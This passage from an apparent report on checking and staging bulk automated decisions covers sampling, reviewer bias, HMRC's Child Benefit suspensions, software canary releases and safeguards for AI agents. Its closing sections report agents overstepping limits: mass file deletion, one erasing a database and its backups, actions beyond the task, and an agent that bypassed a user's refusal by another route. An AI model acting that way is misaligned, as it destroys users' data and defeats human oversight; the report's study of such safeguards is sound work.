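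A study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026 found a gap of the same size. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a team of 24 people reviewed 45,004 documents from an opioid archive using prediction software. The elusion test found no relevant documents among the discards, which put the share of relevant documents the team had caught at 100%. A random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. Both results could be accurate, because the missing documents were among those that human reviewers had read and wrongly dismissed.

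Even the 64% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 75%. The random sample contained 1,000 documents, but the estimate depends only on the 73 that were relevant. When relevant items are rare, even a large sample can contain too few of them for a precise estimate.

The sample for a bulk action should therefore cover every route an item can take. A benefit agency could sample the claims that its rule flagged, those it did not flag, and those that staff cleared after a flag. Checking only one of these groups could make the agency's corrections one-sided, as with the VA prompt.

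### When the checker is wrong

The calculations above assume that reviewers always recognise an error. If they catch only a share s of the errors, a sample appears to have an error rate of sp instead of p, and the rule for a sample with no apparent errors becomes:

upper limit ≈ 3/(s × n)

If reviewers catch only half of the errors, for example, finding none in 300 items means that the error rate is probably below 2%, not below 1%. Under the plan with 315 checks, they would pass a batch with a 2% error rate 61% of the time instead of 12%.

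Reviewers can also flag correct decisions as errors. If they do this for 1% of correct decisions, a batch with no errors would fail the same plan 39% of the time. A second person should therefore check each flagged decision before it counts towards the pass limit. This adds little work because few decisions are flagged.

Reviewers sometimes miss errors because they see the model's answer first and trust it too readily, a tendency called automation bias. A reviewer who reads "not eligible", followed by a fluent explanation, may look for reasons to agree instead of working out the answer independently.

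In the Redgrave study, a lawyer with expertise in the subject first judged the 1,000 sampled documents without seeing any AI output and marked 73 as relevant. The researchers then showed him a language model's reasons and citations for documents he had marked as irrelevant. Of 151 such judgments, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline.

If the ten changes were right, the expert had originally missed ten of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. The study used his judgments as the standard for everyone else's. But the model may have persuaded him to change some judgments that were already correct. Cameron points out that the study had no second expert to settle the question and did not test whether the model could also persuade him to reject documents he had marked as relevant. It also had no control group to show how many judgments he would have changed just by rereading the documents.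 He kept his original view in 135 cases, so he did not defer to the model automatically, but the results do not show which changes were corrections and which were unwarranted deference.

A better experiment would give reviewers a mix of right and deliberately wrong model answers, with a convincing explanation for each. A second group would judge the same items without seeing the model's answers. If the first group did worse than the second on the items with wrong answers, the difference would measure how much those answers had misled them. An organisation could run this test on its own staff before relying on them to check a model.

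Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer sees 49 correct ones for every mistake and may come to expect the next one to be correct. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* describes a field experiment on this problem. The researchers gave labelers feedback on tasks with known answers, of which either 20% or 50% were examples of the rare event. They also varied whether labelers answered yes or no or gave a probability. Labelers missed fewer rare events when the feedback was split 50/50 and when they gave probabilities.

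This suggests adding known errors to the items that reviewers check. Reviewers would then encounter errors more often, and the share of planted errors they catch would give an estimate of s in the formula. The organisation would need to exclude the planted items when it estimates the batch's error rate. It should also ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the model's.

A reviewer who has only the original records cannot detect some errors, like those in the Child Benefit case. But a sample is small enough that an agency can gather new evidence for it. Telephoning 300 families would take 50 hours at ten minutes per call.

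Using a second model as the checker is cheaper, but the two models may share a fault. At the correlation between leading models described earlier, the second would catch only about 40% of the first one's errors. If it approved 300 sampled decisions, the upper limit would be 2.5%, or 600 people in a batch of 24,000. Even if it checked all 24,000, it would approve every error that both models always make.

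### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

An organisation can still use a second model's judgments if it measures their errors against human judgments. In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, a model labels a large number of items and people label a small random sample. The organisation then uses the difference between the people's labels and the model's in that sample to correct the model's overall result.

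Suppose a second model reviews all 24,000 decisions in a batch, and people review a random sample of 300 without seeing its answers. The model marks 4% of the other 23,700 decisions as wrong. In the sample, it marks 15 as wrong (5%), while people find nine errors (3%). The model therefore overstates the error rate by two percentage points, and subtracting this from 4% gives an estimate of 2% for the batch.

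The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 3%. The combined estimate is lower because the model labeled a larger share of decisions as wrong in the sample than in the whole batch. The sample probably contained more real errors than usual by chance, and the combined estimate uses the model's labels to adjust for that.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula. In words, it is:

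estimate = λ × (model's average on the items without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the items with both

The example uses λ = 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the model is biased, because the same bias appears in both parts and cancels out. With a suitable λ, the estimate is also at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

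How much the model helps depends on r, the correlation between its labels and the human ones. If the model has labelled a very large number of items and λ is set to its best value, n human labels give about as precise an estimate as n/(1 − r²) human labels would without the model. For 300 human labels, that is almost 1,600 with a correlation of 0.9, 400 with 0.5, and only about 313 with 0.2. A model asked to check its own decisions may approve them all, and then its labels add nothing.

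*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested a case of weak correlation, using 5,360 comparisons in which both people and language models had stated a preference. Each trial used human labels for 100 to 500 comparisons and only the model's labels for another 1,000 or 2,000. Across 1,000 repetitions, the standard method with a tuned λ was only slightly more accurate than the human labels alone. A new version that first learned to identify the comparisons where the model tended to agree with people did significantly better.

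Two other recent papers help organisations plan how to use scarce human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many human labels a study needs when the number of model labels is fixed. If the model's labels contain no useful information, the study needs as many human labels as it would without them. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) considers how to divide human labels between training the model further and measuring its remaining errors. Each label is used for only one purpose, because a model tested on the items it was trained on would look more accurate than it is.

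According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of prediction-powered inference in AI evaluation assume that the rule for sampling items is fixed in advance. Reviewers who find an error and then look for more like it may learn a lot about its cause, but they cannot treat the extra items as a random sample in the standard formula. They need to keep those items separate from the random sample or use a newer version of the method designed for such cases.

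The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. If reviewers see the model's answers and simply agree with them, the human and model labels will match, and the correction will be zero. The estimate will keep all the model's bias, but the perfect agreement will make it look very precise.

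## How should a bulk action be rolled out in stages?

In a staged rollout, an organisation acts on a small share of the batch, waits for the results and continues only if they are good enough. The results can show how people respond to a letter and whether software carries out the decisions correctly. A sampling check can't show either, though it can find wrong decisions before anyone acts on them.

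HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) seemed to be rolling out its action in stages when it set out to stop Child Benefit payments to families who had left the UK. It ran a pilot and began the full rollout slowly, but it still suspended payments to about 14,000 families who were entitled to them. The case shows in detail how an action can go wrong between a pilot and a rollout, although it involved data matching and no learned model. HMRC also said that its decision-making was not automated, because staff made each decision to suspend a payment.

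### The pilot

The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. A family can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so payments can continue for years after the family has moved abroad. HMRC hoped to find these families in the Home Office's travel records. The records come mainly from information passengers give before a journey, so they include people who then missed the flight. The Home Office warned HMRC that the records were only a starting point for enquiries and could not establish where someone lived.

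The law that allowed HMRC and the Home Office to share data required a pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 of these, for reasons such as the claimant's death or a government posting abroad. Experienced staff then checked payroll records and dropped another 527 people who seemed to have jobs in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, immediately suspended their payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

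HMRC concluded that 61% of the families it investigated in the pilot were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million of incorrect payments, and that the full programme would save about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 minimum the government usually expects. But the pilot also stopped payments to the remaining 39%, or 1,411 eligible families. HMRC saw the results as support for suspending payments at once, and expected eligible claimants to face only a small administrative burden.

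### Three changes before the rollout

In May 2025, staff at a planning workshop decided to move the payroll check from the start of the process until after HMRC had suspended the payments. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements.

The workshop also approved a longer form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU and three other countries). Some of these claimants might still be eligible under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU, and HMRC wanted enough information to tell. The new form had 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot, and HMRC did not test it. HMRC believes that most claimants in the rollout received this form, but could not tell auditors how many.

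The remaining change was an accident. The pilot had used travel data from the previous 12 months, but the rollout data covered five years, and HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Tesco employee who lost his payments in October 2025 because of a five-day family holiday in Vienna in 2023, which a 12-month window would not have included.

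HMRC had been watching the share of claimants who matched the travel data, which was about the same as in the pilot. But a match rate does not show which trips produced the matches. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 claimants match in a pilot, all because of trips in the past year. If 2,000 of 100,000 also match in the rollout, but 1,200 of them because of older trips, the rate is still 2%. It is unclear why HMRC's rate stayed steady, since a longer window should have added matches. Counting departure dates by year would have revealed the change.

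In June 2025, a month after the workshop, HMRC cited the pilot's results when it asked the cross-government board that oversees such data sharing to support a wider rollout. HMRC did not mention the changes to the process, and the rules did not require it to. The board now asks departments each year to declare such changes. An annual check may be too slow, since HMRC's rollout did most of its damage within three months.

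### What the pilot could predict

The pilot's 3,656 enquiries were a large sample, but HMRC handled none of them the way it handled cases in the rollout. Like Atlassian's run on 30 sites, the pilot could not show how often a different process would be wrong. A pilot's results apply to a later process only to the extent that the sources of error stay the same.

The pilot's records could at least have given a rough forecast for the payroll check. Without that check, HMRC would have suspended payments to the 527 people it had dropped. If all of them were eligible, the share of mistaken suspensions would have risen from 39% to 46%. In the rollout, it was 59%:

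| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible by enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The 59% represents 14,156 people, made up of 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared and 8,829 whom HMRC confirmed as eligible in other ways. The National Audit Office said in a press release that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants. That figure probably counts only the 8,829, and it understates the number of people affected. In a September 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive gave updated figures of about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible (Marks, 2026).

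Both numbers are uncertain. After the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and it thinks this explains why the share of eligible claimants was higher than in the pilot. Some of those it cleared may therefore have been ineligible. But HMRC also ends the payments of people who never reply, so the 9,300 counted as ineligible may include eligible families who missed the letters. That count had fallen from 9,600 in March 2026 as HMRC reconsidered some decisions.

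### From 2,000 enquiries to 24,000

HMRC opened only 200 to 400 enquiries a week at first, then scaled up from mid-September. The weekly figures also include about 370 late cases in which HMRC did not suspend payments at the start.

| Period in 2025 | Enquiries opened | Calls handled | All enquiries at least four weeks old by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July to 14 September | 1,999 | 504 | 962 |
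| 15 September to 12 October | 11,589 | 3,152 | 1,999 |
| 13 October to 2 November | 10,582 | 8,159 | 9,564 |

HMRC gave claimants a month to reply, but it began to scale up when fewer than half of the first 2,000 had had the full month. The number of active enquiries implies that staff had closed only about 240 cases by then. HMRC then opened 21,428 enquiries in six weeks. It recognised the problem in mid-October but kept opening enquiries until the end of the month. About 10,600 people, 44% of the total, entered the process during or after the week the problem became apparent.

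Calls from claimants were the main warning. HMRC handled 85 in the week of 11 August and 2,156 in the week of 13 October. But calls were already 10% of active enquiries in that August week, close to the 13% in mid-October. This share also falls when the number of enquiries grows quickly, because people who have just been sent a letter have had little time to call. It fell from 8% to 4% in the first week of the scale-up.

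HMRC also tracked the number of complaints about Child Benefit enquiries overall, which did not rise. It set no targets for claimants' experience.

### Each stage must last longer than the detection delay

Suppose an organisation acts on 100 items in the first week, 1,000 in the second, 10,000 in the third and 100,000 in the fourth. If it takes three and a half weeks to discover that the action is wrong, the fourth stage is already under way and the mistake may have reached more than 60,000 items. If each stage had lasted four weeks, the organisation would have made the same discovery during the first stage, after acting on 100 items. The rule is therefore:

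length of each stage > detection delay + time needed to halt

HMRC's first wrong suspensions probably occurred around the beginning of August. In mid-October, HMRC noticed the effect of removing the payroll check, according to a written answer to Parliament by the minister Dan Tomlinson (*Child Benefit*, 2026). Detection therefore took ten or eleven weeks and halting took about two more, but the slow first stage lasted only seven weeks.

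If HMRC had kept to its early pace of about 286 enquiries a week for all 14 weeks, it would have opened about 4,000 instead of 24,000. When it restarted in March 2026, it capped enquiries at 50 a week. Under that cap, the six weeks of rapid growth would have exposed at most 300 people instead of 21,428.

A slower pace can make a mistake harder to notice, though. If HMRC had opened 50 enquiries a week, it would have received only a few dozen calls a week after six weeks, and those might not have attracted attention. An organisation that starts slowly therefore has to look for errors instead of waiting for complaints. If HMRC had telephoned 100 of the first claimants in August, and the early cases resembled the later ones, it would have found about 59 eligible, when the pilot would have led it to expect 39. HMRC would then have detected the problem in perhaps two weeks instead of ten, and faster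 detection also allows shorter stages.

The order in which results arrive can also mislead. Eligible people have a strong reason to reply quickly, while an agency may need months to close the cases of people who have moved away. In Marks's figures, 8% of the cases HMRC had closed by the end of December 2025 were ineligible, but by the end of February the share was 41%. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from 13 January, Marks said HMRC had confirmed about 5% of all cases as non-compliant, and the committee's chair remarked that this was "a lot of pain to have gone through". The final figure was within the 30% to 50% range that Marks expected.

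A fair comparison should use cases of the same age. HMRC could have recorded the share of pilot claimants who proved their eligibility within four weeks of the letter, and compared it with the same share for each week's new cases. If the share was much higher in the new cases, HMRC could have paused the rollout without waiting for the slow cases to close.

### Staged release in software

Software companies routinely release new versions in stages. They call the first group to receive a new version the canary, after the birds that miners once used to detect dangerous gases. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how engineers send a small part of the traffic to the new version and leave the rest on the old one. They wait, compare the two groups, and either continue the rollout or withdraw the new version.

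Suppose a new version fails on 20% of requests. If it receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail, instead of the 20% that would fail if the company released it everywhere. That does much less damage but is also easier to overlook, so engineers have to compare the new version's failure rate with the old version's. HMRC's count of complaints could hide failures in the same way, because the claimants in the rollout were only about 0.3% of the families receiving Child Benefit, and the count also covered other enquiries.

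A server that has just restarted may be slow whichever version it runs, so comparing it with one that has been running for weeks could make a good release look bad. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to the widely used release tool Spinnaker, recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the new one, of the same size and receiving the same type of traffic. Google also warns against replacing the whole system and comparing its performance before and after, since something else may have changed in the meantime.

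A bulk action can have a comparison group too. HMRC could have randomly assigned half of its first 2,000 claimants to get the old form and half to get the new one. If fewer people with the new form had proved their eligibility after a month, the form would have been the likely cause. Because HMRC changed several things at once for everyone, it's now impossible to say exactly how much harm each change did.

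The last element is a rule for when to halt the rollout. Engineers using Spinnaker can mark a measure, such as the error rate, as critical, so that a bad result on it immediately fails the whole canary. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures and choosing ones that reflect problems users would notice. A rise in memory use may harm nobody, and if it keeps stopping good releases, staff may start to ignore the process or switch it off.

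Canary releases prevent only some failures. *Canary analysis*, an older article by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation app Waze estimated canary releases could prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

### An update without stages

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices around the world, according to The Hacker News (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that a records system used by more than half of Britain's GP practices also failed.

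CrowdStrike's software looks for signs of an attack, and the company regularly sends it new patterns to look for. The update contained such patterns, which were written rules, separate from the product's machine-learning models. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of pattern had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. In the company's tests and earlier releases, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never had to read the missing value. One pattern in the July update specified something else for that field, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

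In an earlier review, CrowdStrike (2024) said that it had released the update because of tests from March, trust in its automatic validator and several successful earlier releases. The validator missed the error because it was built on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values. Like HMRC's pilot, the earlier releases had not tested the part that later failed.

Even a very short first stage would probably have been enough here, because computers crashed the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of routine notification. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1,000 computers and waited an hour, most of them would presumably have crashed. A crashed computer may be unable to report an error, so the halt rule would also have needed to count computers that stopped reporting.

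CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a canary group first and then to successively larger groups, called rings. After each group, it waits to collect data, and this wait is called bake time. It also lets customers choose when and where to install updates, so a hospital can wait until others have tried them.

### An update that passed every stage

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that delivers websites and applications to users around the world. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration change disrupted it for almost nine hours. InfoQ (2025) reports that the failure affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites.

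Unlike CrowdStrike's update, the Azure Front Door change went through several stages. *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, a post by mohitmishra786 on a personal engineering blog, explains why they did not help. The change took five to ten minutes to spread, while a protection system watched for crashes. The servers loaded the new configuration and reported that they were healthy. The crashes began more than six minutes after deployment, when a background process cleaned up old data. By then the change had passed every stage, and the system had saved it as the last known good configuration, the version it would use for recovery.

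If this account is correct, the stages were shorter than the detection delay. Waiting 15 minutes after the first group of servers received the change would probably have confined the crashes to that group. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) reports that Microsoft blocked configuration changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. Advania's *Azure Front Door*, a summary by an IT company, lists more stages, longer bake times and a "Food Taster" that checks each change before it reaches live servers. Microsoft said in a later post that it had finished its work on how configuration changes spread.

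Restarting a paused rollout can also cause trouble. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident, which ended on 1 October 2026, in which a temporary restriction interrupted a network gateway update designed to roll out gradually. When the update resumed across several regions, requests rose so much that the service managing the gateways became unreliable. Resuming at the previous speed, or with a backlog, can create a new bulk action, so it's safer to restart with a small stage.

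### Who should be in the first stage?

The first stage should resemble the whole batch, except that small groups may need more than their proportional share, as in a sampling check. In HMRC's rollout, one such group was claimants in Northern Ireland. The Detail reports that a Belfast mother flew to Italy from Belfast and returned through Dublin. The Home Office had no record of her return because there are no passport checks on the land border. Of the 826 people in Northern Ireland whom HMRC investigated (the group of about 800 in the earlier sampling example), 744, or 90%, were eligible.

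Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which might have been too few to reveal the problem. But if 90% of them had been mistakes, 126 families would have been eligible, compared with the 55 that the pilot's average would predict. That difference is far too large to be chance, so 140 cases should have been enough to reveal the problem to anyone who looked at Northern Ireland separately. The problem may have been less severe in the pilot, though, because the payroll check would have removed some of the eligible families before HMRC suspended their payments.

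HMRC could also have looked separately at the results for people who return by ferry and for self-employed people, whom the payroll check does not cover.

A pilot should also use the same staff and procedures as the full rollout. Experienced staff ran HMRC's pilot, so it could not show how temporary staff would manage.

A staged rollout also requires choosing who bears the risk first. A software company can test a release on its own employees' computers, but employees may use the product differently from customers. A benefit agency has no such volunteers. It can make the first stage safer by giving people time to reply before it stops their payments, and by calling them to check that they understood the letter. But if it drops this help in later stages, it will be using a process it has not tested.

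### HMRC's second rollout

HMRC's restart in March 2026 followed many of these principles. It restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and excluded claimants in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. It gave everyone a month to reply before suspending their payments. Staff called and texted claimants, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. HMRC capped new enquiries at 50 a week, then raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April.

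By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, so the average pace after mid-April must have been well above 100 a week. It had closed only about 650 of them, or one in six. Almost half of the people in the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout, though that share may change as the slower cases close. The rest were eligible, so choosing whom to investigate remains difficult. The main improvement is that an eligible person who replies in time now has to answer a letter but doesn't lose any payments. In the earlier formula, the harm per item has fallen much more than the error rate.

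HMRC has since moved from this closely monitored phase to normal operation. If staff no longer check every case or call claimants as often, the results from the monitored phase will be a less reliable guide to current performance. Marks also wrote that HMRC and the Home Office were again considering a longer travel window, with safeguards such as excluding absences from before the family claimed the benefit. A longer window could be reasonable, because someone who moved abroad three years ago may still be receiving payments. But HMRC would need to test it in a new first stage, because it would be a new process.

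### Harms that take longer to appear

A short first stage finds large, immediate problems. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* says this stage usually lasts between a few hours and a day and looks for "obvious harm", such as a fivefold increase in crashes. The group in this stage is too small to reveal subtle effects.

Bulk actions against people often cause harm that takes longer to appear. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes a single parent in Yorkshire who received a letter saying she had moved to Spain. She had never been there and had no passport, so she assumed the letter was a scam and ignored it until her Child Benefit failed to arrive. If HMRC had checked on claimants like her a few days after sending the letters, it would have found no calls or complaints.

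Other mistakes appeared months later. By the end of April 2026, half a year after HMRC had stopped opening enquiries for the first rollout, about 300 people had asked it to reconsider a decision. Waiting for all such requests before each new stage would make the rollout very slow. An organisation can make each stage long enough for the most serious harm it expects, such as a missed payment, to appear, and keep following the first group while later stages continue at a limited pace. If a slower harm appears in the first group, the organisation will know which later groups to check.

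Some faults appear only at large scale. At 300 enquiries a week, HMRC's staff could probably answer the phone and read most replies promptly. At 5,000 a week, active enquiries reached almost 22,000. Such a backlog cannot appear in a first stage of 50 people, so it is safer to increase the pace in several steps than to go straight from a small test to the whole batch. In the week of 15 September, HMRC opened more than five times as many enquiries as in the week before.

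### The cost of waiting

While an organisation waits, the fraud or abuse it is trying to stop continues. For HMRC, the cost of waiting would have been fairly small. At 2026–27 rates, Child Benefit for two children is £44.95 a week. If each of the 9,300 ineligible families had two children, their payments would total about £418,000 a week. Delaying all these cases by six weeks would have cost about £2.5 million, or 4% of the £60 million HMRC estimates it saved through the first rollout.

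The fast rollout also caused a delay. At the end of October, HMRC had more than 14,000 other matches that it had not started to investigate, and it did not resume opening enquiries until March. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year, and now expects the programme's total savings to be lower than the £350 million it first estimated.

Waiting can do much more harm when attackers are active. CrowdStrike designed its rapid updates to respond to new threats at "operational speed", and a computer without the latest patterns is easier to attack. Suppose a platform has a list of 50,000 suspected scam accounts, and each real scam costs its victims £2 an hour. Postponing the suspensions by an hour costs victims about £100,000. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the rule is wrong about the whole list, and that suspending everyone would then do £10 million of harm. A small first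 stage that revealed the fault would prevent almost all of this harm, saving about £200,000 on average. It is therefore worth running if it takes less than about two hours.

If the fault took a day to appear, waiting would cost £2.4 million, far more than it would save on average. The platform could still limit the damage by immediately blocking all 50,000 accounts from messaging strangers, then suspending them in stages as evidence came in. An honest user would then lose one feature for a day, while most scammers could not reach new victims.

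Stages can also warn the people an action is aimed at. If a platform removes 1% of the accounts in a coordinated network, the operators may move the rest before the next stage. A platform that has identified 100 separate networks could instead remove one small network completely, check whether it included any honest users, and then continue with the others. No network's operators would be warned by a partial removal, and a mistake in how the platform identifies networks would affect only the first one.

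## How can a wrong bulk action be stopped and undone?

When someone wins an appeal, the organisation usually corrects only that case. If the action was part of a batch, the result is also evidence about every other item, because whatever caused the error may have affected them too. Sometimes one appeal is enough to show that a whole group of decisions was wrong. For example, if a reviewer recognises that a stored cartoon is satire, every removal based on it was wrong. More often, the reviewer learns only that one decision was mistaken, and the organisation has to look at how other appeals from the batch turn out.

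### When to reopen a batch

If 20% of appeals against a platform's suspensions normally succeed, the probability that the first five appeals from an ordinary batch all succeed is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. A platform with 10,000 ordinary batches a year would see this about three times, so it can pause the action and reopen the batch whenever the first five appeals all succeed, without waiting for more. In the case of the Colombian police cartoon, 210 of 215 appeals succeeded. At that rate, there was an 89% chance that the first five would all succeed.

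The probability that the batch is sound also depends on how common faulty batches are, so it is not the same as the 0.03%. If one batch in 100 is faulty and 90% of appeals from a faulty batch succeed, one successful appeal raises the probability of a fault from 1% to about 4%. Three in a row raise it to 48%, and five raise it to 95%.

Real success rates are often above 20%. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through their internal systems. Maynard, in *DSA appeals*, puts the share at about four in ten for the second half of 2025, using figures the platforms reported themselves. The higher the normal rate, the more successes the trigger needs:

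| Normal success rate | Chance that the first five all succeed | Successes in a row needed to keep that chance below 0.04% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 5 |
| 30% | 0.24% | 7 |
| 40% | 1.0% | 9 |

The platform should use the normal rate of successful appeals for the type of action, because rates vary between policies. A very high normal rate suggests that the policy or its enforcement is faulty in every batch. The platform also needs to decide in advance which appeals to count. If it looked for five successes in a row anywhere among 100 appeals, instead of only in the first five, it would find them in about 2.4% of ordinary batches with a 20% success rate.

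### What appeals leave out

People who appeal are not a random sample of the batch. Those with the clearest evidence may appeal first, so early appeals in an ordinary batch may succeed more often than later ones. The first five appellants may also all be claimants on weekly pay, and the rule may be right for everyone else. The trigger should therefore pause the action and start a random check of the remaining items, with extra checks on people who resemble the successful appellants. The operator can wait for the results before reversing the whole batch.

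Many people who are wronged never appeal, which delays the trigger. In Michigan, appeals resolved only about 7% of the fraud cases. At that rate, about 70 people would be wronged for every five who appealed, and if only 0.5% appealed, 1,000 would be. The organisation also has to decide the appeals before it can count them. For a fast action, the trigger will usually come too late to prevent errors, but it can still start the repair.

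### What a reversal needs

After pausing the action, the organisation has to find everything the action changed. For each item, it needs a record of the batch and of the rule, stored image, model version or command behind the action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that keep information between tasks, similarly recommends linking every payment, message or deletion to the record that justified it, so that if the record turns out to be wrong, the links show which effects need repair. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back an action.

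Such records let an organisation correct cases that nobody has appealed. HMRC, for example, used payroll records to clear 5,327 of the people whose Child Benefit it had suspended.

Someone also has to review the batch when the trigger fires. Meta had still not done this a month after its alert about the cartoon. A named person should have to answer each alert by a deadline, and the action should stay paused until they do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a challenge should begin with an identifier for the action, and that the organisation should state who reviews it. Outsiders must also be able to challenge an action. If an employee's AI agent changes a customer's record, the customer should not need access to the employee's software to get it corrected.

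The reversal must also undo later consequences. Suppose a platform bans accounts that reach four strikes, and a user has five, two of them from a wrongly stored image. The platform should remove those two and recalculate the account's status. That leaves three strikes, so it should lift the ban and any bans on linked accounts. Restoring an old copy of the account instead could erase valid strikes that came later. Similarly, an agency that cancels a debt should refund what it collected and withdraw any penalty. The organisation should then check that the reversal took effect, since some of Discord's bans remained after staff had cleared the accounts.

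Reversing a whole batch is also a bulk action and can be wrong too. If a platform has suspended 10,000 accounts and 6,000 belong to honest users, restoring all 10,000 also brings back 4,000 scammers. The platform could restore every account but block each one from messaging strangers until it has checked that account.

### Limits built into an agent's tools

An AI agent can finish a bulk action before anyone notices, so the main protections have to be in place before it runs a command. One is a preview that shows how many items the command will affect. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for running language models' actions safely, suggested that online services offer such "dry runs" for users to approve. The count should come from the system that will carry out the command, because the agent's own estimate may contain the same mistake as its plan. If a preview had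 shown that clearing a test folder would delete 48,218 live files, the developer who lost them would probably have stopped the command.

A cap on how much an agent can do at once has to count changes, such as deletions, because a single command can make many of them. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs failures in cloud services and runs at most 20 commands before deciding whether to keep the changes. A limit on commands would not have helped PocketOS, where one request erased the whole database. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back agents' actions until it has checked them, and it can count deletions. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it was allowed to change, and Cordon cancelled the command because it would have deleted too many files. There should also be a cap for the whole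 task, because an agent limited to 100 deletions per command could still delete 48,000 files with 480 commands.

Instead of refusing a large action, the tool can ask a person to approve it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes a formula for deciding when to ask:

rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the options) × (1 − reversibility)

Each type of action has a reversibility score from 0 to 1, based on 30 past recoveries that people had labelled. Rolling back a configuration scores 0.9 and restarting a service scores 0.1. A combined score also accounts for the action's blast radius, and a person must review the action if this score is below 0.6. A restart with the largest blast radius has a combined score of 0.1 and goes to review, while one with a tenth of that radius has a combined score of 0.91 and runs automatically.

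This formula is weak because it compares each action only with the other options. If blast radius is measured in servers and the largest option would affect 10,000, a restart of 4,000 servers scores 0.64 and runs without review. Organisations that use the formula should add an absolute limit.

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can reach if the other checks fail. The GoEX design retrieves only the keys for the services the task requires, so an agent asked to send an email does not receive the key to the user's bank account. The agent at PocketOS was not limited to the keys its task required.

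A system can also make deletion recoverable. STRATUS moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, and refuses any action it cannot undo. A service could also hide deleted data for 30 days before erasing it. The agent must not be able to erase the backups too, as one did at PocketOS. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

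### Why frequent approval requests lose their value

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. The researchers replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. But in real use, people also approve 97% of the agent's requests to run commands, though most of those are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task.

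Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a model checks each command and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. A human check, like a second model, adds little if it tends to miss the same mistakes as the first check.

People may also approve requests even after asking for the chance to refuse them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do. Under these rules, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task. Users had approved 133 of them when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

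*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, so a tool should not treat it as a sign of growing trust. It suggests that approval requests show whether an action can be undone. When one interviewee refused several requests, the agent continued by another route. A refusal therefore needs to block the effect, such as deleting a certain folder, not just one command that would cause it.

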